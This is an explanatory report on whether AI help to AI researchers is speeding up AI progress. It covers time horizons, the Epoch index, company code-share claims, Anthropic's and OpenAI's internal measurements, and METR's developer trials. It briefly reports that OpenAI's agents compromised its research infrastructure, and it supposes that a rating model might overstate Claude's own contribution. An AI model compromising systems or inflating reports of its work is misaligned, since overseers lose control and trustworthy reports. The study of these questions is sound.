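# Whether AI assistance to AI researchers is already speeding up AI progress

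## What would it mean for AI assistance to bend a capability trend?

AI companies increasingly use their own AI systems to build the next ones. The systems write and run code, repair the software that researchers depend on and carry out experiments, and in some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results deserve a follow-up. The *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026 calls this practice AI R&D automation. It can form a loop, because better AI can do more of the research that produces better AI. The loop may already be speeding up AI progress, or AI assistance may so far have saved researchers only a little work. Finding out which requires a way to measure the speed of progress and a careful account of how AI assistance would change it.

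### Straight lines on a logarithmic chart

A capability trend is the change over time in some measure of what the best AI systems can do. Several of these measures grow exponentially, meaning they multiply by the same factor over equal periods of time. The doubling time of such a measure is how long it takes to double.

On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks almost flat for years and then rises sharply. It is easier to read on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 32 to 64. A quantity that doubles every eight months climbs one such step every eight months, which makes a straight line. If the doubling time falls to four months, the line stays straight but becomes twice as steep. In two years, the slower quantity grows 8-fold and the faster one 64-fold.

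Much of the argument about AI progress relies on two measures. One comes from METR, a nonprofit that studies how well AI systems can work on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs the AI system on each task six times and fits a curve of success rate against human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

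OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long GPT-5 works, since AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people used for comparison are closer to new hires than to people who know the project well. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

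The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines 41 benchmarks (standard tests with scored answers) into a single number per model, because any one benchmark stops being useful once the best models score close to 100%. Epoch works out how hard each benchmark is by comparing models that took several of them, and places models and benchmarks on the same scale. In Epoch's formula, a model's expected score depends on its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal.

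On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2, where slope measures how sharply scores rise with capability, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model with an ECI of 130, should score about 5%. GPT-5, with an ECI of 150, should score about 73%. Epoch AI chose those two anchor values for convenience, and an ECI score means nothing by itself, but a ten-point gain is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. A horizon that doubles twice a year would therefore appear as a steady rise of about ten ECI points a year, with no need for a logarithmic axis. For both measures, a change in the trend's slope indicates faster or slower progress.

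### From faster code to faster progress

The company figures that make headlines are about code, and several steps separate code from a capability trend. A hypothetical researcher, Ana, can illustrate these steps. Her typical project takes ten working days. She spends five writing code and the other five reading, choosing experiments, interpreting results, and talking to colleagues.

Her employer gives her a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code by itself. She now produces code five times faster, so her coding uplift is five. The coding part of the project shrinks from five days to one, but the rest still takes five, so the project takes six days instead of ten. Her researcher uplift is how many times more research value she produces with AI than without it when her other resources stay the same. Here it is ten divided by six, or about 1.7.

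Ana may do somewhat better than this, because someone whose coding takes less time will choose projects that need more of it. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose conclusions some of his colleagues dispute, uses a standard economic formula that allows for this shift and would give her an uplift of about 2.2. Kwa also distinguishes serial researcher uplift, in which every researcher works X times faster, from parallel uplift, in which the company has X times as many researchers. The two can differ in value because twenty researchers get in each other's way more than ten who work twice as fast.

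Suppose everyone at Ana's company gets the same labour speed-up of 1.7. Their experiments still need compute, the computing power that a company uses to train models, run experiments or run AI agents, and finishing the code early does not supply any more of it. The research speed-up is how many times faster AI research as a whole advances because of AI help, and it accounts for this limit. Kwa uses a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which the pace of research equals labour speed to the power 0.55, multiplied by compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, a labour speed-up of 1.7 gives a research speed-up of about 1.3.

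Research is also only one source of better models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, but developers can also raise capabilities by buying more chips, without any new idea. If each source had supplied half of past progress, and AI help sped up only improvements in methods, overall progress would run about 1.16 times as fast as before. Ana's fivefold gain would then shorten a doubling time of eight months to just under seven, a change that ordinary variation between model releases could easily hide.

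The sizes in this example are invented, and the real ones are in dispute. The speedup shrinks in the same way in Kwa's own calculation, which starts with Anthropic's report that its staff merge 8 times as much code as they used to and ends with a speedup of about 2.8 times for researchers and 1.8 times for research as a whole.

We can also follow the chain backwards, from a faster trend to the researcher uplift it would require. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that AI must speed up research work by far more than double before overall progress doubles. On Ana's assumptions, doubling the trend would take a research speed-up of 3 and a researcher uplift of more than 7. Faster coding alone could not achieve this on her old mix of work, because her project would still need five days even if coding took no time. Even on Kwa's more generous formula,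 she would have to code about 54 times faster. So if a trend did double in speed with no other input to explain it, AI would very probably be helping with much of the half of her job that isn't coding.

### Three claims that people confuse

The modest claim is that researchers are more productive with AI tools than the same researchers would be without them. An experiment or a good survey can in principle settle this. The claim can be true even if the capability trend does not change at all.

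A stronger claim is that AI help has made progress faster than it would otherwise have been. Testing this claim requires a comparison with a world nobody can observe, in which the same companies had the same chips and people but no AI assistance. The trend line alone is not enough. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI help might just offset the slowdown, keeping the line straight when it would otherwise have bent downward. The line could also steepen for an unrelated reason, such as a sudden jump in spending on chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that models when AI will automate AI research, used to assume that today's rate of progress matched what people would have achieved alone. It dropped that assumption in a 2026 update, judging that AI help had started to matter.

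Another claim is that AI help makes progress speed up continually. Cunningham and colleagues define this precisely as self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if outside inputs such as human labour and chips stop growing. This requires feedback strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If the feedback is weaker than that, each round of improvement adds less than the one before, and the boost fades. Their models do not tie self-sustaining acceleration to full automation, the stage at which AI systems can do all of AI research without people. Fully automated research could still slow down if ideas ran short or experiments had to wait for chips.

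The phrase "recursive self-improvement" has made the confusion worse. Whitfill and Cunningham, two of that paper's authors, found that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, some for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, and some for AI that improves itself with no human involved. So someone who announces that recursive self-improvement has begun may mean only that engineers use coding agents. The two economists stopped using the phrase as a technical term.

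### A steeper line and a curve

When people say that progress is accelerating, they can mean two different things. A doubling time might drop from eight months to four and stay there. Growth is then exponential both before and after the change, and the line on a logarithmic chart is straight except for one point where it becomes steeper. Or the doubling time might keep falling, so that the line keeps bending upwards. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the difference in terms of the relative growth rate, the percentage by which a quantity grows in a given time, which stays constant in exponential growth and rises without limit in super-exponential growth.

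The table starts with a model that has a time horizon of one hour and shows how many months its successors take to reach longer horizons in three invented cases. In the curve, the first doubling takes eight months and each later one takes a quarter less time than the one before.

| Horizon | Old line: doubles every 8 months | Steeper line: doubles every 4 months | Curve: doubling time keeps falling |
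|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 hours | 24 | 12 | 18.5 |
| 32 hours | 40 | 20 | 24.4 |
| 128 hours | 56 | 28 | 27.7 |
| 512 hours | 72 | 36 | 29.6 |

The steeper line stays ahead for more than two years. Then the curve overtakes it and, on paper, passes every finite value before month 32. No real process would do that, since something would run out first. Growth can also be faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity. This would happen if the doublings took 8 months, then 4, then 2.7, then 2 (eight divided by the number of the doubling). *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* ties reaching infinity by a fixed date to the time one trip around the feedback loop takes, which would have to shrink towards zero.

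The shapes also suggest different causes. A tool that gave every researcher a fixed boost and never improved would steepen the line at first, and how long the new slope lasted would depend on how fast ideas became harder to find. Help that improves with each new model could steepen the line repeatedly, producing a curve. A steeper line is therefore evidence that something has changed, but weak evidence that each new model is speeding up progress more than the last.

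The two are hard to distinguish in real data because a short piece of a gentle curve looks straight. METR fits an exponential to its time horizons because, for models released between 2019 and March 2025, it matched the data much better than a hyperbola, a curve that goes vertical. That comparison does not cover later models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, includes a method for detecting sudden accelerations, but Epoch AI acknowledges that the method looks for a single breakpoint and that real accelerations might be more continuous.

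### What the two sides point to

Until autumn 2026, the evidence for an acceleration came mainly from public trends and company figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cited a time horizon that now doubles about every four months instead of every seven. It also cited growth in code, which the company admitted almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In November, METR added a report based on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that the models' benchmark capabilities had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), a METR employee who did not work on the report,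 warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Doubters point to losses along the chain and to other explanations for fast progress. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of spring 2026 that seemed to be ahead of trend on some measures. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 4 times as productive, but Todd preferred Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6 times, which he thought would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times. He thought an unusually large training run or chance was a more plausible cause. In September, Naam's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) set out a sceptic's case against a runaway loop, and Cunningham and colleagues judged from a rough calibration that the feedback was getting stronger but was not yet strong enough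 to sustain itself. All three wrote before METR's report, which is harder to explain away but covers only one company and easily measured kinds of task. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version.

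## How much of the AI companies' own work do AI systems do?

AI companies have published many figures on how much of their own work AI systems do. They started with code, which is the easiest to count, and by autumn 2026 they were also publishing estimates for research as a whole. The percentages are hard to compare because each company chooses what counts as AI's work and what total to measure it against.

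### Shares of code

Google gave one of the earliest figures in October 2024, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than 25% of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Google later reported 50% and then 75%. These percentages exclude the much larger body of older code that Google maintains.

In May 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 80% of its merged code, meaning changes its engineers had accepted into their shared codebase, to its Claude models. Claude's share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025.

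The Decoder's headline about Anthropic's report said "over 90%", while The Next Web's was *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic explains the difference in a footnote. Its leaders have publicly estimated that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, but they include scripts and experimental code, which often never reach the shared codebase. The 80% covers only lines merged to production. It is also a conservative figure, because the software that traces lines back to Claude misses some of them, and other programs automatically generated some of the lines not attributed to Claude.

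Anthropic's figure for code volume suggests that these gaps matter. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all of them her own, would now merge 800. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of those, the other 160 would be more than she used to write by hand. But Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing code rather than typing it, so they probably don't type more than before. The extra lines are more likely to be automatically generated files and unattributed Claude code. If she types less than she did in 2024, more than 87.5% of the 800 lines came from other sources. The calculation is rough because it mixes a company-wide share with a typical engineer's output, but it makes the leaders' 90% look plausible even for merged code.

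### The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. He said programmers would still specify what a program should do and make the overall design decisions.

Six months later, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. The following month, in an interview with Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, he called the forecast "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true on many teams but not uniformly. Several news articles reported the claim without this qualification.

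Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* soon disputed that claim, even on the generous reading that Amodei had meant only Anthropic. Redwood put AI's share of merged code across the company at about 50%, with a minority of teams near 90%. The company-wide share would be closer to 90% if it included all code that was useful even once. Redwood's 50% figure was an informed guess based on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees.

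Redwood forecast that AI would reach 90% on a reasonable definition in 9 to 15 months, between December 2025 and June 2026. Anthropic's measured share of "more than 80%" for May 2026 fits that forecast fairly well. Amodei was right that the share would rise but too early on the date, since it was still below 90% by this measure eight months after the latest date he predicted. Gaps in attribution may account for the difference.

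Redwood Research also argued that readers should put little trust in off-the-cuff remarks from an executive who benefits if progress looks fast, and asked Anthropic to publish the number in a formal document with a clear definition. The 2026 footnote provides much of what Redwood asked for.

### What more code can show

A rising share of AI-written code is good evidence that engineers have changed how they work, but much weaker evidence that they achieve more, because very different situations can produce the same share. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If an agent now writes 90 of them and she writes 10, AI's share is 90% and she saves most of her typing time. If she still writes 100 and the agent adds 900 lines of charts and test scripts that she wouldn't have bothered to write, the share is also 90%, but she saves no time and gains only whatever the extra lines are worth.

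Redwood guessed that even if AI really did write 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code easy to produce and staff at an AI company use their own tools as much as possible to test them and learn what they can do. A reader of the post objected that good engineers vouch for whatever they merge, and thought less than a fourfold gain would be surprising. Anthropic's later evidence on code quality partly supports the reader. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal to it by mid-2026.

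But even well-written code may not matter much. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. Anthropic presents this as work that would not have happened without AI, so the company's gain is the value of having fewer errors, which may be far less than the value of four years of an engineer's time.

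Code volume has an advantage over a share because it isn't capped at 100%. Code merged per engineer at Anthropic stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work on their own for longer. The baseline for the factor of 8 is a little unclear, because the report's introduction compares 2026 with 2021–2025, while the detailed passage compares it with 2024 alone. The two baselines differ because output had already risen during 2025.

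Lines of code are a poor measure of value, though. Kwa warns that AI-written code may be more verbose, and he estimates that 8 times as much code means far less than an 8-fold gain in research. The number of commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, has also probably grown faster than programmers' productivity. Anthropic's figures show about one billion commits in 2025 and, by mid-2026, a pace of about 14 billion a year.

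More code also means more work for the people who review it, and if they have to read all of it, their reading speed limits the gains from writing code faster. Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, where an automated Claude reviewer now also checks every proposed change. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

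### The research that Claude "leads"

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) extends beyond code to how much of AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. To measure AI's share of the work, the company built a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index.

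The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. As Mint describes the levels in *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI that "collaborates" (AL3) can do large portions of a task under close human direction, and one that "leads" (AL4) can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. An AL5 system would notice a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it.

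Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on about another two thirds, so more than 90% of the work was at AL3 (collaboration) or above. None of the measured work reached AL5, the level above leading. These levels are a stricter measure than earlier counts of AI use. In an earlier survey, Anthropic employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work, most commonly to fix errors and understand existing code, which would not normally amount to leading a project.

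"Leads" has a broader meaning here than in everyday use. An engineer who asks Claude to find out why a training run keeps crashing, and then checks its answer, has probably handed over AL4 work, even though she chose the problem and decided whether to accept the solution.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages and documents. Models can rate far more work than people could, but in-person conversations leave no record, and a model might overstate Claude's contribution. A constant bias of that kind would distort the 26% more than it would distort the rise. But the rise could exaggerate Claude's improvement if many tasks sat just below the line between "collaborates" and "leads", because a modest improvement could have pushed them over it at about the same time. A 26-fold increase in work at AL4 therefore does not mean that Claude became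 26 times as useful.

The 26% share also doesn't translate directly into time saved. If Ana, the hypothetical researcher whose project takes ten days, hands 26% of it to Claude and spends no time supervising, she finishes in 7.4 days, a researcher uplift of about 1.35. The uplift would be higher if the tasks where Claude collaborates also went faster, and lower if Ana spent time supervising. But if Claude instead leads three and a half days' worth of extra work that Ana would otherwise have skipped, its share of the enlarged project is also 26%, and she finishes no sooner.

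METR, an outside organization, reported on the same company in November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that people still controlled the research and that much of the acceleration came from their use of AI as a research assistant. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Both findings fit an index with a lot of work at AL3, a growing share at AL4 and none at AL5.

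The agreement is reassuring, but Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking much of the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the redactions in a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. He also wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to determine, and promised a report with the company's own analysis within weeks.

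### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI's most detailed figures, from *Research acceleration* (September 2026), measure how heavily its researchers use coding agents. The paper values each person's use at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

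The rise was recent and sudden. Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart in *Research acceleration* as showing a median near zero in February, around $150 in June and early July, and roughly $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that staff gained access in late July to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the jump could reflect a higher price per unit of work rather than more work. Some of the extra agent use may also have gone into recovering from a shutdown. On July 20, OpenAI shut down the system in which it ran training, after finding that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and researchers then spent weeks rebuilding their workflows under new restrictions.

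OpenAI also compares how long agents run with how long people work. Until June 2026, agents' total running time across the research organisation was below total human working time. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called this three days of "research output", but OpenAI measured only running time. Six hours that an agent spends on a hopeless approach count as much as six productive hours. But agents work fast, so one of their productive hours may be worth several human hours. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the figure more carefully, as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

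OpenAI used a list of research activities from Epoch AI to sort the text its agents produced. The list covers deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing, and communicating results. The amount of text in every category grew between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs grew notably afterwards. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total.

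That last finding is weaker than it looks because planning takes few words. An agent could propose an important experiment in one sentence and then write thousands of lines of code to run it, so the proposal would barely affect a count of text. OpenAI's description of its own practice is better evidence that people still make most of the decisions.

Agents also seem to have taken over some of the help that researchers at OpenAI used to get from colleagues. Fewer researchers post in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken its place. Attendance has fallen at several teams' office hours for researchers with faulty experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a new high in August 2026. But OpenAI's compute had also grown a great deal since its records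 began in January 2025, and more compute would allow more experiments even without agents.

Based on its own measurements, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

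### Reading the public record of Codex

OpenAI develops Codex, its coding agent, in a public repository, so outsiders can study the code without the company's help. Epoch AI used the record of changes to estimate how much work OpenAI's engineers do in a day. The study covers 7,524 merged pull requests (proposed changes that the project accepted) from April 2025 to June 2026. About 500 accounts contributed, and Epoch focused on 41 core contributors who had permission to edit the repository directly.

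For each pull request, three AI models from different companies estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would need to produce that change alone and without AI tools. The models saw the description, the number of lines changed in each file and a sample of the code. Epoch took the middle estimate, spread the hours evenly over the days the contributor worked on the change, and added up each person's hours for each day. A total above 24 means the person produced more in a day than an unassisted engineer could working around the clock.

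| Quarter | Days of work in the sample | Days worth 12 hours or more | Days worth 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The share of days containing work that would take more than 24 hours without AI rose from 2.0% to 8.2% in a year, but the starting figure comes from only two days in a quarter with little data. The change was clearer at the turn of the year, when the share jumped from 1.0% to 5.1%. Code volume at Anthropic also began to grow faster in 2026, so records from two companies suggest a change at about the same time. Even in the latest quarter, however, three in four days contained less than 12 hours' worth of such work, which a hard-working engineer could do in a day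 without AI.

The estimates are uncertain. The three models ranked the changes by size in nearly the same order, but on a typical pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. For the same day's work, one model could estimate 30 hours and another 12, which a person could work in a day. METR had checked a similar method against human estimates and found the models consistently within a factor of two to three. But METR's models read full records of the agents' work, so Epoch does not claim the same accuracy. These 41 people also build a coding agent for a living and probably use one more than most researchers do.

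Epoch treats its result as an upper bound on the time saved because, without AI, the engineers would have built less or something simpler instead of spending 30 hours on the identical change. Anthropic's four-year repair job overstates the benefit for the same reason. Measuring the real saving would require comparing them with engineers who did similar work without AI, and the Codex record contains no such group.

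## Do AI tools make experienced developers faster in randomized trials?

A randomized trial provides the comparison group that the Codex record lacks. Researchers randomly assign which people or tasks get AI, so any difference between the two groups is due to AI or chance. METR ran two such trials with experienced open-source developers, who maintain software that anyone can read and use. In the first, in early 2025, the developers took longer when they could use AI. In the second, which began in August 2025, they were probably faster with AI, but METR doesn't trust the result because so many developers disliked working without it.

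### The first trials found gains

The earliest trials tested GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as a programmer typed. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, recruited 95 freelance programmers and asked them to write a basic web server in JavaScript. The group with Copilot finished 56% faster, and less experienced programmers gained more. However, only 70 of the 95 completed both the task and the survey that followed it.

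In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a more complex task, and those with AI were about 21% faster. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that this result became statistically weaker once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

In both trials, the researchers had made up the tasks. Cui, Demirer and colleagues instead studied the real work of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Those with Copilot completed 26% more tasks. Weekly pull requests in the study rose by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and by 7.5–8.7% at Accenture, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). But counting pull requests has a similar weakness to counting lines, since a developer can split one change into three without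 doing more work.

### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

METR wanted to study real tasks and use a measure that developers couldn't inflate by writing more code. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers from well-established projects that averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years and made 1,500 commits.

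Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, splitting up anything that would take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. Because the tasks were listed first, writing longer code or submitting more pull requests could not improve the result.

On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat window and agent. METR gave the developers basic training in Cursor and paid them $150 an hour.

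The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI.

The developers did not expect this result. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing the work they still thought it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning also predicted savings, of 39% and 38% respectively. Errors this large are a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask staff how much AI helps them. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Davison asked Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, what caused the gap, and he replied that the study could not fully explain it.

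The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, and AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time. They seem to have known where AI would help more and where it would help less, but greatly overestimated how much it would help overall.

### How METR measured the time

Developers reported how many hours they worked before and after another contributor reviewed their changes, so the total includes reading, testing and making corrections as well as writing code. This measure is broader than coding uplift, but it leaves out much of what goes into researcher uplift, such as deciding what to work on.

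People who misjudge how much time AI saves might also misreport their hours. Becker and colleagues checked the reported hours against screen recordings. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on recording length and 24% based on the developers' own reports.

They also had to deal with some bad luck in the coin flips. The tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder: developers had forecast that they would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 for the others. A simple comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, which partly reflects that difference. To correct for it, METR fitted this equation:

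log(time) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here "AI" is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The forecast accounts for task difficulty, and b measures the remaining difference between the two groups. The percentage change in time is e^b − 1, so a b of about 0.174 corresponds to the 19% slowdown.

Some tasks had not been reviewed when the trial ended, so METR filled in the missing review times with averages. When it instead assumed an extra hour of work after review for one group and none for the other, the slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

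### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. They call this part of their analysis speculative, because splitting 246 tasks into smaller groups leaves little data in each.

Two of the causes concern what the developers already knew. AI helped them least on familiar kinds of task. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a set of changes) thought AI had saved him three hours, while another said that no agent could outperform the dedicated maintainer of a specialised part of the code. Developers also relied on unwritten knowledge, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay so that older software would keep working.

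The size and complexity of the projects made the work harder for the AI, and its output was often unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. All of them had to modify AI-written code, and more than half said it often needed major changes. In the recorded sessions, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that adds up to about 15 minutes, and writing the prompts takes more time.

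The fifth cause is overoptimism. The developers could stop using AI whenever it slowed them down, but they thought it was saving them time. Some may also have preferred it because the work felt easier. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor.

Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before, so lack of practice could explain the slowdown, but METR saw no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. The only developer initially recorded as having more than 50 hours of experience was about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial began. AI had slowed him down, and including his tasks reduced the experts' apparent advantage to roughly zero.

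Some readers suspected that hourly pay had encouraged the developers to work slowly. Hourly pay could explain the result only if it slowed work with AI more than work without it. METR did not pay a bonus per task because developers might then have cut corners or split up their work.

### What the first trial leaves out

The result applies to the tools of early 2025. Developers finished most of the tasks in February and March of that year, before Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus. METR had preliminary evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core code for a task but left out documentation or important tests. A model that also completed those parts could have changed the result.

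The trial also gives little evidence about small new projects or unfamiliar code, where Becker and colleagues think AI may well have sped people up substantially. Both are common at AI companies. An engineer who maintains the training software resembles METR's developers, but a researcher who writes a short script to test an idea is starting a small new project.

This also helps explain why the earlier trials found gains. Peng and colleagues asked for a simple new program, with automatic tests to show when it was finished, so there was no existing code to know. Where developers did real work, experience seems to have mattered. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), the 26% gain at Microsoft, Accenture and the third company was concentrated among junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing. The result for senior developers is much closer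 to METR's than the 26% average is. However, *Echoes of AI* (2025) cites earlier research in which senior participants were faster with AI than junior ones.

The tools differed too. Developers in METR's trial used Cursor's agent on 55% of the tasks where they could use AI, but early agents needed much more guidance than later ones. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) describes all the earlier productivity studies as tests of autocomplete or chat tools, which is not quite right for METR's trial.

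### The second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as more open-source developers were adopting agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. The 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, and METR again randomly assigned which tasks they could use AI on.

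With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time per task, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These estimates correspond to working about 1.2 times and 1.04 times as fast. Both intervals include zero change, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR called the first figure a "speedup of -18%", meaning that developers were faster with AI, but the minus sign has caused confusion. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the returning developers' result as essentially unchanged from the first trial, which would make sense only if −18% meant a slowdown. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) confirms that it meant a speedup, contrasting a "material acceleration" from newer models with the earlier slowdown. Other people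 have read the sign correctly but mistakenly treated the number as firm. *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) warns against posts that announced an 18% productivity boost, since METR considered the data too compromised to support one.

The evidence for a change between the trials is stronger than the evidence that either group in the second trial got faster. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that, if the trials were independent, chance alone would produce a shift as large as the one from +19% to −18% about once in 40 comparisons. But the trials weren't fully independent, because ten developers took part in both. The six from the first trial who didn't return may also have differed from those who did.

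Even at the most favourable end of their interval, 38% less time, the returning developers would be only 1.6 times as fast with AI. On the assumptions used for Ana, the hypothetical researcher, doubling the speed of a capability trend would take a researcher uplift of more than 7. But the trial mostly covers late 2025, before code volume at Anthropic began rising faster and agent use at OpenAI jumped.

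### How people avoided working without AI

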